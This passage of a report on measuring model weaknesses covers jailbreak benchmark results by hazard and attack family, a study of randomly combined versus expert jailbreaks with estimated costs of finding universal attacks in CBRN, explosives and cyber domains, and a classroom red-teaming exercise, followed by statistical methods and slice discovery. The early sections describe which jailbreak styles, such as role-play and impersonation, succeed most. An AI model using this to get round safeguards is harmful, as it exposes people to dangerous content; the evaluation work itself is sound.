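| Intellectual Property | 14.06 | 22.66 | 8.60 |
| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71 | 20.60 | 2.89 |
| Non-Violent Crimes | 8.85 | 20.45 | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46 | 19.74 | 8.29 |
| Indiscriminate Weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 |
| Sexual Content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |
| Sex-Related Crimes | 7.29 | 16.87 | 9.58 |
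| Violent Crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | 14.06 | 16.05 | 1.99 |
| Child Sexual Exploitation | 5.21 | 14.78 | 9.57 |
| Overall | 11.08 | 18.65 | 7.57 |

Role-play and template attacks had the highest average unsafe-response rate, 35.7%, followed by attacks that place the request inside a structured format, at 32.8%. Encoding tricks, direct instructions to override the rules, and two kinds of small textual change had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, slightly above the 11.08% for plain requests.

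The attack success rate for encoded requests may be low because the model can't decode them rather than because it refuses them. A more capable successor might decode them and comply. A team can check by sending harmless questions in the same encoding and seeing whether the model answers them.

Maple and colleagues left one of the twelve attacks out of the results because they found a problem with how the evaluator handled it. That attack represented the Content Framing and Deception family, so the family has no score, and a team using the results should treat that family as untested.

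MLCommons publishes averages by hazard and by attack family, but not for each combination of the two. It withholds the finer results partly to limit misuse and partly because it can't yet give them reliable margins of error. The hazard averages also combine very different models. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged close to zero. Three of the larger models produced fewer unsafe responses under attack than on plain requests. The table may therefore be a poor guide to what the developer of a large model should fix first.

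### Gap or absolute rate

Violent Crimes is the worst hazard by gap but ranks ninth of eleven by rate under attack. Intellectual Property is the worst by rate under attack, followed by Hate, which ranks eighth by gap.

The two rankings suggest different fixes. Plain requests about violent crime produced an unsafe response only 3 times in 192, so the models usually refuse them, and the attacks get around that refusal. A team would try to make the models still refuse when the request is reworded. For Hate, 34 of 192 plain requests produced an unsafe response, and attacks raised the rate only modestly. The team would do better to start with the plain requests, or to check whether the policy on them is clear.

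The absolute rate under attack better shows how often an attacker gets what they asked for, while the gap between the rates with and without the attack shows how much the attack contributed. Neither measures severity. Few teams would fix Intellectual Property before Indiscriminate Weapons, even though its rate under attack is higher.

The gap ranking is also nearly the reverse of the baseline ranking, because rates under attack differ by only 8 points across hazards while baselines differ by 19. Maple and colleagues note that hazards with high baselines have less room to rise, but this probably explains little because every rate is below 23%. The way they selected requests affects the baselines and therefore the gap ranking.

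Sexual Content is the only hazard whose rate fell under attack, from 20.31% to 17.67%. Maple and colleagues give several possible explanations for such drops. For example, the models may have failed to understand the altered prompts or may have recognised a jailbreak and refused it, or the evaluator may have been unable to decode the responses. Their results don't distinguish between these explanations. The drop is also small, equal to about five of the 192 baseline responses, so it could be due to chance.

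Judge error makes all of these numbers less certain. Compared with human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because they would produce an attack success rate of at least 37.9%, about twice the measured 18.65%. The labelled set contained 859 responses to attacked versions of only 15 requests, and it probably had a larger share of difficult cases than the full benchmark. It also had no examples of two of the attacks.

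If the judge makes errors at the same rates on plain and attacked responses, subtracting the two versions of the earlier formula gives

$$\text{measured gap} = (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\times\text{true gap}$$

If a judge wrongly flags safe responses at the same rate for plain and attacked prompts, these false alarms cancel when the plain unsafe-response rate is subtracted from the attacked one, although the measured gap is smaller than the true one. But responses to attacked prompts are harder to judge, so the false-alarm rates may differ. If they were 5% for plain prompts and 15% for attacked ones, a model that never gave an unsafe response would still show a gap of 10 points.

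### Cheap attacks find the same weak domains

Filling in a grid with attacks designed by experts is expensive. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested whether randomly assembled attacks could be used instead (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It collected 67 jailbreak techniques, generated 1,000 random combinations of them, and had an experienced tester assemble another 500. It ran both sets on leading commercial models in June and July 2026, with requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

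An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks and 385 of the 500 expert attacks were universal in at least one domain. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. Neither set produced a universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The expert attacks were far stronger than the random combinations, but the weak domains ranked in almost the same order under both. Across ten model-domain pairs, the two susceptible models in five domains each, the Spearman rank correlation between average success rates was 0.93, where 1 means identical order. A team could therefore use random combinations to find the domains that need attention, then pay for expert attacks there to learn how serious the weakness is, since random attacks alone would greatly understate it.

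Ten pairs from two models is a small sample, and some of the agreement may come from one model being weaker than the other overall. Both sets also used the same ingredients. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and those attacks might expose a different domain. The method is also of little use for a model that resists nearly everything in the random set.

Random assembly also lets testers compare success rates with and without each technique, because it includes each one independently of the others. Some techniques raised success in every domain on both susceptible models, while others helped only in some domains. Expert attacks are less suited to this comparison because the expert keeps reusing the same favourite techniques.

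Timm and colleagues also saved money by testing in stages. They tried every attack on eight requests per domain and kept only those that worked on at least four. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, then ran those that worked on at least half on the full set of 72. The first stage takes one ninth as many tests as running every attack on the full set. If the eight requests are a random sample, an attack that works on 75% of requests has less than a 3% chance of failing the first stage.

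They then estimated what an attacker with their tools would spend to find one universal attack.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

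The entries of more than $14,200 are statistical lower bounds where random search found nothing. Without the cheap first stage, the estimate for Grok 4.5 in the chemical domain rises from $102 to $719.

The judge missed the largest share of successful attacks in biology, the domain where the models look most robust. Compared with human labels, it missed 33% in biology and 11% in cyber. With a 33% miss rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The judge probably misses fewer successes from the strongest attacks than the average rate suggests. The 27% miss rate in explosives would also put a perfect attack below the threshold, yet attacks on both susceptible models passed it. Even so, a team should check biology responses by hand before concluding that the domain is safe.

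### How often an attack is used and how often it works

A grid gives the success rate of each type of attack when testers use it, but doesn't measure how often real users will try it. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) recorded both how often each technique was used and how often it succeeded in a classroom exercise. They asked 48 master's students to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian-English model, and labelled the techniques in the resulting 1,364 conversations. The attacks succeeded in 185 of them.

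| Attack family | Share of conversations (%) | Success rate (%) | Share of all successes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 51.0 | 15.1 | 57 |
| Conflicting goals | 45.7 | 11.9 | 40 |
| Overloading the model's attention | 21.2 | 13.1 | 21 |
| Persuasion | 18.3 | 14.4 | 19 |
| Poisoning the conversation | 14.5 | 17.2 | 18 |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 10.2 | 9.4 | 7 |
| No technique | 8.1 | 6.4 | 4 |
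| Claiming special privileges | 7.3 | 11.0 | 6 |
| Ready-made automatic triggers | 3.7 | 23.5 | 6 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many conversations combined several techniques. "Poisoning" means introducing misleading or gradually escalating material into the conversation, not into the model's training data.

Automatic triggers, text strings that earlier researchers had found by computer search, had the highest success rate but appeared in only 12 successful conversations. Impersonation had a lower success rate but appeared in 105. Impersonation is therefore the better place to start to reduce the number of successful attacks by users like these students. The success rate matters more if the concern is one determined attacker who will look for whatever works.

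The success rates also depend on the students' task. In one of the nine tasks, getting the model to break an arbitrary rule, 48% of attempts succeeded, so any family of techniques used often in that task looks more effective than it otherwise would. Breaking the rates down by both task and technique would help separate the two effects, but with 185 successes in total, many combinations would have very few.

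Impersonation did better than encoding here, as role-play did in the MLCommons results, even though the models and tasks were very different. Presenting a request as part of a harmless project, such as research, was the technique the students most often used on its own, and the only one that succeeded at least once in all nine tasks. It may belong to the family MLCommons couldn't score.

A team with a deployed model can estimate from its logs how common each attack family is, but those figures will change after retraining. People whose usual approach stops working may try another, so a family that was rare before could become common.

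## Telling a real weakness from a chance low score

Teams usually look first at the lowest-scoring cell in a corruption sweep or attack grid. The model may really be weak there, but chance has probably lowered the score too, because a cell is more likely to come last if its test items happened to be unusually hard. How much chance contributes depends on the number of items in each cell and the number of cells.

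### The precision of one cell

If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and a tester scores it on $n$ independent items, the observed accuracy varies from one test set to another with a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An ImageNet-C score for one corruption at one severity uses 50,000 images, so its standard error is at most about 0.2 percentage points, which occurs at 50% accuracy. A score for one class in the same condition uses only 50 images, so its standard error at that accuracy is about 7 points. The 22-point gap between ResNet-50's errors under impulse noise and elastic distortion is therefore far too large to be chance. A 10-point gap between two classes in fog could easily be chance, since the standard error of that difference is also about 10 points when both accuracies are near 50%.

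A classifier's score has an error attached even if the classifier gives the same answers each time it runs on the same 50 files, because those files are only a sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces a 2026 report from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The 7-point error applies to generalized accuracy, which is what a team needs to know before it spends money on a repair.

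*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error with every score and taking 1.96 standard errors on either side as a 95% confidence interval. This works well for 50,000 images but badly for small samples. If an attack succeeds 3 times in 20, the interval runs from about −1% to 31%, and if it never succeeds, the interval has zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that even with 100 questions, these 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions that stays between 0 and 100%. The Wilson interval is 5% to 36% for 3 successes in 20 and 0% to 16% for none in 20, so 20 failed attempts don't show that a model is safe from that attack.

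### The lowest of 1,000 equal classes

Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 50% on each of 1,000 classes in fog, and the team tests each class on 50 images. No class is weaker than any other, but the scores will spread out around 50% with a standard deviation of 7 points. The lowest of 1,000 such scores falls on average 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest-scoring class will score about 27% on average.

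If the team then collects 50 new images of that class, it should expect a score near 50%. This is called *regression to the mean*. A result picked for being extreme tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. If the team had retrained the model in between, it would probably have credited the retraining with a 23-point gain, even if the retraining did nothing.

This problem is worse in the full table, where ImageNet-C's 75 conditions and 1,000 classes give 75,000 cells. If those cells were independent and all had a true accuracy of 50%, the lowest would score about 20%. Because the cells share photographs, the real lowest score would be somewhat higher.

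Clinical trials have the same problem when researchers look for patients whom a drug doesn't help. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated trials in which the drug had no effect in one subgroup. The standard estimate was unbiased for that subgroup when it was named in advance, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time. The same method was clearly biased for whichever subgroup looked worst in each simulated trial, and its intervals contained the true effect only 81% of the time. The subgroup that looked worst was the one with no drug effect in only 51% of trials.

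### Comparing the old and new models on the same inputs

The simplest way to guard against a false repair is to run the old model on the new images too. In the example above, the old model would also score about 50%, so the apparent gain would disappear.

Testing both models on the same inputs also makes the comparison more precise, because an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller recommends pairing results this way for that reason. If two models' scores on individual questions are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. The reduction should be larger for a model and its retrained copy, which tend to make many of the same mistakes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also advises comparing models item by item and reporting a confidence interval for the difference.

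McNemar's test is the usual paired test for answers that are simply right or wrong. It uses only the $b$ items that the new model alone gets right and the $c$ items that the old model alone gets right. If the models are equally good, each of these items is as likely to be in one group as the other. The p-value is the probability that $b+c$ fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as $b$ and $c$.

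An attack might succeed on 7 of 20 requests before retraining and on 3 of the same 20 afterwards. The drop from 35% to 15% looks like a useful repair, but the totals alone don't determine its p-value, which also depends on how many of the three later successes are on requests where the attack worked before.

| Requests newly blocked | Requests newly successful | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.13 |
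| 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.34 |

Even in the best case, where retraining blocked four more requests and let no new ones through, a change this uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. McNemar's test can't give a p-value below 0.05 unless at least six requests change outcome. If the team had used a different set of 20 requests for each model, it would need a test for independent groups, such as Fisher's exact test, which gives a p-value of 0.27.

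This doesn't show that the retraining failed, since 20 requests are too few to tell. Miller gives a formula for how many a team needs:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the difference between the two models on a single item. The $z$ values are 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the second row of the table reflects the true rates, $\sigma_d^2$ is 0.26 and $\delta$ is 0.20, so the team needs about 51 requests. In one of Miller's examples, where $\sigma_d^2$ is 1/9, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points requires 969 items.

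Language models often give different answers to the same request, and averaging the scores from several attempts removes some of that noise. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against making the model's output less random to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

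McNemar's test also assumes that the team chose the new model before looking at these results. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that the test's stated error rate no longer holds if a team picks the best of several candidates on the same items or reuses those items across rounds.

### Allowing for the number of cells

Before retraining, the team has to decide which low-scoring cells deserve attention. Suppose it tests each of the 1,000 equal classes against the hypothesis that its accuracy is at least 50%, and flags any with a p-value below 0.05. This flags classes with 18 or fewer correct answers out of 50, and about 32 classes will score that low by chance.

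The Holm correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. The team sorts its $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Every cell before that point counts as a real weakness. With 1,000 classes, the first threshold is 0.00005, which a class meets only if it scores 11 out of 50 or lower, so the unlucky class at 27% would not count as a weakness.

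The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cells, so a team that flags 40 cells can expect about two of them to be mistakes. The team finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05\,i/m$, then flags the cells with the $i$ smallest p-values. The table shows both corrections applied to ten invented cells, omitting the four with p-values above 0.1.

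| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

Without correction, the team would flag six cells. Holm keeps two and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps five. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually better for choosing what to investigate, since a false alarm leads only to a second test. Holm is better suited to a public claim that a particular weakness exists. Its guarantee also holds however the cells are related, while the standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive correlation.

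*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models. Comparing every pair without correcting for multiple comparisons produced at least one false alarm 19% of the time. Bonferroni correction, which applies Holm's first threshold to every test, reduced this to 4%. Among six real models tested on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards.

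The number of tests can be much larger than it looks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used McNemar's test to compare ten safety filters on the same prompts, which involves 45 pairs. EvalTree, a tool that arranges test questions in a tree of skills, runs a test at many of the tree's nodes. A team also has to decide which tests to count together. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to its main tests and left the others uncorrected, labelling them exploratory. That is reasonable if the team chooses its main tests before it sees the results.

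### Choosing on one half and measuring on the other

These corrections help a team decide which cells are weak, but not how weak they are. A cell that still counts as weak after correction was picked for its low score, so that score probably exaggerates the problem.

One remedy is to split each cell's items at random into two halves, rank the cells on the first half, and measure the accuracy of the worst ones on the second. With the 1,000 equal classes, the lowest score on the first 25 images would be about 19%, but the same class would average 50% on its other 25. As with training and test data, all corrupted versions of a photograph have to go in the same half.

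Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, did this with language-model leaderboards, where the same bias makes the top scores too high and the bottom ones too low. They split the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times, each time ranking the models on one half and scoring them again on the other. On average, the leading model's score was 2.38 percentage points too high.

The second half gives an unbiased but noisy estimate, with a standard error of 10 points for 25 images. Xu and colleagues therefore also developed a correction that uses all the data. It draws many smaller random samples of tasks, ranks the models again in each, and measures how much the winner's score in the sample exceeds its score on the full set. It then scales the average excess for the sample size and subtracts it from the leader's score. In the split-half test, this reduced the error from 2.38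 points to 0.73. Their theory assumes a fixed number of models and a growing number of tasks, so it offers little assurance that the correction works for 1,000 classes with 50 images each.

Splitting the test set in half can also show whether score differences among a group of models are real. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) trained many copies of a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and some copies exceeded 95%. But when the copies trained for longer, those that did well on one half of the test images were barely better than average on the other half. A team that retrains a model several times and keeps the highest scorer may therefore gain almost nothing.

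The same check works on classes. If the classes' scores on the two halves have a correlation of $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the scores on all the data as $R = 2r/(1+r)$. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) used this method to test whether separate training runs improve a language model on the same problems, and found a reliability of about 0.9. For the 1,000 equal classes, the reliability would be close to zero, so ranking them would be pointless.

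### Shrinking towards the family average

Real classes do differ, so a low score is usually part weakness and part luck. Shrinkage estimates the two parts by moving each score towards the average of a family of similar cells, such as all classes in fog or all attacks that use role-play:

$$\hat\theta_i = \bar y + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}\,(y_i-\bar y)$$

Here $y_i$ is the cell's observed score, $\bar y$ the family average, $\sigma_i$ the cell's standard error, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true accuracies. The team can estimate $\tau^2$ by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the observed scores.

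Suppose the class scores in fog average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their variance is 100, and sampling accounts for $7.07^2 = 50$ of it. That leaves 50 for $\tau^2$, so the fraction in the formula is one half, and a class that scored 26% gets an estimate of 38%. With 200 images per class and the same $\tau$, the fraction would be 0.8 and the estimate 31%, because chance affects a score less when the sample is larger. In the example with equal classes, the fraction would be about zero and every estimate would be close to 50%.

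Hu and Tang tested shrinkage on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the best of four versions. When they scored the versions on 16 questions, the winners' average advantage was 5.0 points too high. Shrinkage brought that average within 0.6 points of the result on separate questions. Individual runs still had considerable error, because the shrinkage fraction estimated from a single run was imprecise.

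In the simulated drug trials, every shrinkage method estimated the worst-looking subgroup more accurately than the standard method did, and one identified the right subgroup in 65% of trials, compared with 51% for the standard method. But when one cell really is far worse than the rest of its family, shrinkage makes it look better than it is. If failure there would be dangerous, the team should collect more test items for that cell, whatever the shrunken estimate is.

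Mixed models build this kind of shrinkage into a single analysis of all the questions. They often give narrower intervals than simple averages but require more assumptions about the data. NIST's report demonstrates them on 22 language models.

### When many test items come from one source

All these methods need an honest standard error, and the simple formula gives one only if the items are independent. Five rewordings of one harmful request are not independent, because a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If each source supplies $k$ items and the correlation between items from the same source is $\rho$, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

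$$1+(k-1)\rho$$

Suppose the 20 requests in the attack example were four requests, each worded five ways, with a correlation of 0.5 between results for versions of the same request. The design effect is 3, so the 20 requests provide about as much information as seven independent ones, and the evidence for a repair is even weaker than McNemar's test suggested.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much average scores vary by chance on school mathematics problems generated from templates. Between draws of 100 problems, the average score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates, with ten problems each. Confidence intervals that ignored the templates were about equally wide in both cases, and the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

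For such data, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations between items from the same source to the usual formula. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered error was three times the simple one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses another option with paraphrased questions, resampling whole sources instead of single items. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, combines clustered errors with paired tests and corrections for multiple comparisons.

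Both methods work poorly when there are few sources. With ten templates, 95% intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time, and Bowyer and colleagues also found clustered errors unreliable on small tests. Qiu estimated $\rho$ from other problems and widened the simple intervals to match, which raised that figure to between 93% and 98%. A team that tests every new version of a model can estimate $\rho$ from its earlier results.

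Clustering also affects the checks on the judge. Maple and colleagues' 859 human-labelled responses came from only 15 requests, or about 57 per request. Even a correlation of 0.1 between responses to the same request would give a design effect of 6.6, so the 859 responses would be equivalent to about 130 independent ones.

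## Finding the classes and kinds of input that are weak

Even when a low score is real, it doesn't show which inputs the model fails on. Suppose the carmaker's classifier correctly classifies 61% of signs in thick fog. Its errors may be spread evenly across all the signs, or nearly all of them may be on small signs in front of trees. In the second case, the team would know what to photograph next.

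A *slice* is a group of inputs that share a property. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) sets two conditions for an error slice. The model's average loss on the slice must exceed its average loss on all the data by a chosen margin, and the members should be as alike as possible, so that a person can tell what they have in common. For example, the set of all signs a model misreads meets only the first condition, because the signs vary too much.

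The team also has to decide what counts as a failure. If it counts every sign the model misreads in fog, it will include signs the model also misreads on clear days. To find the inputs that fog makes difficult, it can count only signs that the model reads correctly in the clean picture and wrongly in the foggy one.

### Labels the test set already has

Measuring accuracy by class takes no extra work, but it only reveals weaknesses concentrated in particular classes. If the classifier struggles with signs seen from the side, every class loses a little accuracy and none stands out. Finding that weakness requires test images labeled by viewing angle.

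*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) added labels of this kind to ImageNet. Annotators compared each of the 50,000 validation images with three typical images from its class, the three that ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence. They marked which of 16 factors set the image apart, such as pose, background, lighting, size or another object in the way, and described the difference in words. Most images differed in several ways, so the researchers used the written description to pick one main factor for each.

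They then calculated an error ratio for each factor:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1-\text{accuracy on images with the factor}}{1-\text{accuracy on all images}} = \frac{P(\text{factor}\mid\text{error})}{P(\text{factor})}$$

A ratio of 2 means that the model's error rate on images with that factor is twice its overall error rate. For ViT, a transformer-based classifier with 84% accuracy, the ratio was between 2.02 and 2.11 for unusual texture, occlusion, and unusual types within a class, such as a rare breed. The factors that caused problems also varied by object. Occlusion was a problem for snakes but not for clothing and household goods, where errors were associated with style, darkness and texture.

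Some of these slices are very small. Another object blocking the view is the main factor in only 80 of the 50,000 images. If ViT's error rate on them is 32%, twice its overall 16%, the standard error is about 5 points, and the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.4 to 2.6. Splitting those 80 images among the 17 broad object groups in ImageNet-X leaves fewer than five per group on average, far too few to tell whether occlusion matters more for one group than another.

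As with attack families, a factor with a high error rate may account for few errors. Texture is the main factor in only 283 images, so it accounts for about 1% of ViT's mistakes. Pose is the main factor in 30% of images, so it probably accounts for many more, even though ViT handles it better than average.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues examined 2,200 models and found that most had trouble with the same factors, whatever their architecture or training method. Mislabelled images may be one reason. When the researchers compared ImageNet's original labels with a later, more careful relabelling, the original labels were least accurate on the same factors where the best models did worst. Some of the apparent weakness may therefore be correct predictions scored as errors, so a team should check the labels in a weak slice before retraining on it.

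ImageNet-C uses the same 50,000 photographs, so a team could combine the two sets to check, for example, whether fog does more harm when the object is small. Rescoring every factor after retraining is also worthwhile, because training with stronger colour changes made a ResNet-50 less sensitive to colour but more sensitive to pose.

### Searching a feature space

Labels can only reveal weaknesses that someone thought to label. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for patterns among the errors without them. They run the classifier on validation images and use CLIP to convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. Then, for each class, they fit a linear support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that looks for a flat boundary between the images the model got right and those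 it got wrong:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i}\max\big(0,\ 1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image's embedding, and $y_i$ is $+1$ if the model classified it correctly and $-1$ if not. The first term favours a wide margin, the sum penalises images on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and $C$ sets the balance between them. The vector $w$ is the failure direction. An image with a strongly negative $w^\top x+b$ resembles the images that the model gets wrong.

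The SVM uses a flat boundary so that it can capture only a simple pattern. If it can't predict errors on images it was not fitted to, the class probably has no simple pattern of failure in that feature space, and there is little to interpret. If it can, CLIP helps to describe the pattern, because it embeds text and images in the same space. Jain and colleagues embed many candidate captions, such as "a photo of a white cat on grass", subtract the embedding of "a photo of a cat" from each, and choose the caption whose difference points furthest towards failure.

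CLIP's features also worked better than the classifier's own. When a network has fitted its training data perfectly, its features for rare training images are much like its features for easy ones, so an SVM fitted to those features provided little information beyond the network's own confidence.

The method was tested on a model with a known weakness. The model was trained to tell old faces from young ones, using four times as many old men as old women and four times as many young women as young men. Old women and young men made up 33% of the faces then examined, but 89% of those the SVMs flagged as likely errors. Doubling the weight of flagged images in training raised accuracy on young men from 56.8% to 59.0% and on old women from 54.2% to 56.8%. Using the true gender labels instead gave 60.0% and 56.9%. The flagged images were almost as useful as the real labels, but both approaches left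 accuracy on these two groups far below the roughly 90% on the other two.

In chest X-rays, the method found a pattern that nobody had deliberately added to the data. Among images without fluid around the lungs, front-to-back X-rays, which don't require the patient to stand, made up 38% of all images, 55% of the model's errors and 60% of the images the SVM flagged. The model may have been treating the patient's position as a sign of illness.

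Jain and colleagues also tried the method on a corruption. They added Gaussian noise to 10% of ImageNet's training images and 50% of its validation and test images, then trained a small ResNet. It scored 48.9% on the whole test set and 43.0% on the noisy half. The images the SVMs ranked as hardest included more noisy ones than the images on which the model was least confident. But some of the very hardest images were clean, such as photographs of tench, a kind of fish, in odd positions.

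They didn't retrain on the flagged images in this test, because they considered noisy images hard rather than rare and expected no improvement. That expectation is doubtful, since noise was five times as common in the test images as in the training images, and Ford and colleagues had already shown that training with Gaussian noise can greatly improve accuracy on images with that noise.

The test also suggests that if a team pools clean and corrupted images when analysing a sweep, the SVM's single direction may capture the corruption, which the team already knows about. Fitting the SVM to one corruption at a time, such as fog, should be more useful, since any pattern it finds must then distinguish some foggy images from others. A class may still have several separate weaknesses, and one direction per class finds only the most prominent. Clustering methods such as Domino, which fits several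 overlapping groups in CLIP's feature space, can separate these weaknesses more easily.

### Whether people interpret the slices correctly

Clustering tools usually return a set of images, and someone has to work out what the images have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do this. They ran Domino and another clustering tool, PlaneSpot, on a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. As a baseline, they made slices by drawing misclassified images at random. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices, 20 images at a time, and described where they thought the model did badly.

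The researchers then searched for photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They found enough matches (at least 15) for 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on that type of object in general.

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions (%) | Images fitting the description, out of 20 |
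|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35 | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49 | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73 | 12.9 |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. PlaneSpot's slices looked just as coherent as Domino's, but about half the descriptions based on them were wrong. Within the two tools' slices, coherence didn't predict whether a description was correct either. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of those slices.

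Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the tools look for errors. Suppose a test set has 200 photographs of trains in snow and the model misses 60 of them, or 30%, which is the same rate as for all trains. A tool that searches for similar-looking errors could return 20 of those 60. The viewer would see only missed trains in snow and wrongly conclude that snow is the problem.

People also often described the same slice differently. Three students described each slice. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and each gave a different one for 30%.

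A discovered slice is a hypothesis about where the model is weak, and it needs a separate test. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) introduces SemSlicer for this test. SemSlicer takes a description of the slice and aims to collect every matching example, including those the model gets right. If accuracy on these examples is normal, the team can drop the hypothesis before paying for new data.

Newer tools try to make slices easier to act on. *HiBug2* (2025) searches combinations of visual attributes, so each slice already comes with a description. *CB-SLICE* (2026) separates slices where the model predicts a concept incorrectly from slices where it predicts every concept correctly but the combination is rare. The two types might need different training data, but the method depends on complete and accurate concept labels. *GH-ESD* (2025) extends slice discovery to models that detect and outline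 individual objects, and includes a benchmark of real failures that experts grouped into slices. Its repair experiments improved object detection, which is better evidence that the slices are useful than their apparent coherence.

### Describing a language model's weaknesses with EvalTree

For language models, the test questions are already text, so another model can describe what each one requires. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% on geometry problems that use trigonometry. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EVALTREE*, developed a way to find such differences automatically. It builds a tree of skills in four stages:

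1. A language model reads each question with its correct solution and writes a phrase naming the skill required, leaving out the details of the question.
2. An embedding model converts each phrase into a list of numbers, so that similar skills are close together.
3. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, divides the questions into groups. EvalTree tries every number of groups from 2 to 10 and keeps the division with the highest silhouette score, which rewards compact, well-separated groups. It then divides each group in the same way, stopping when no division has a positive score.
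4. Working up from the individual questions, a language model summarises the skills under each node into a description of that node.

The results of the model under test play no part in this. EvalTree adds them afterwards, by calculating accuracy at every node.

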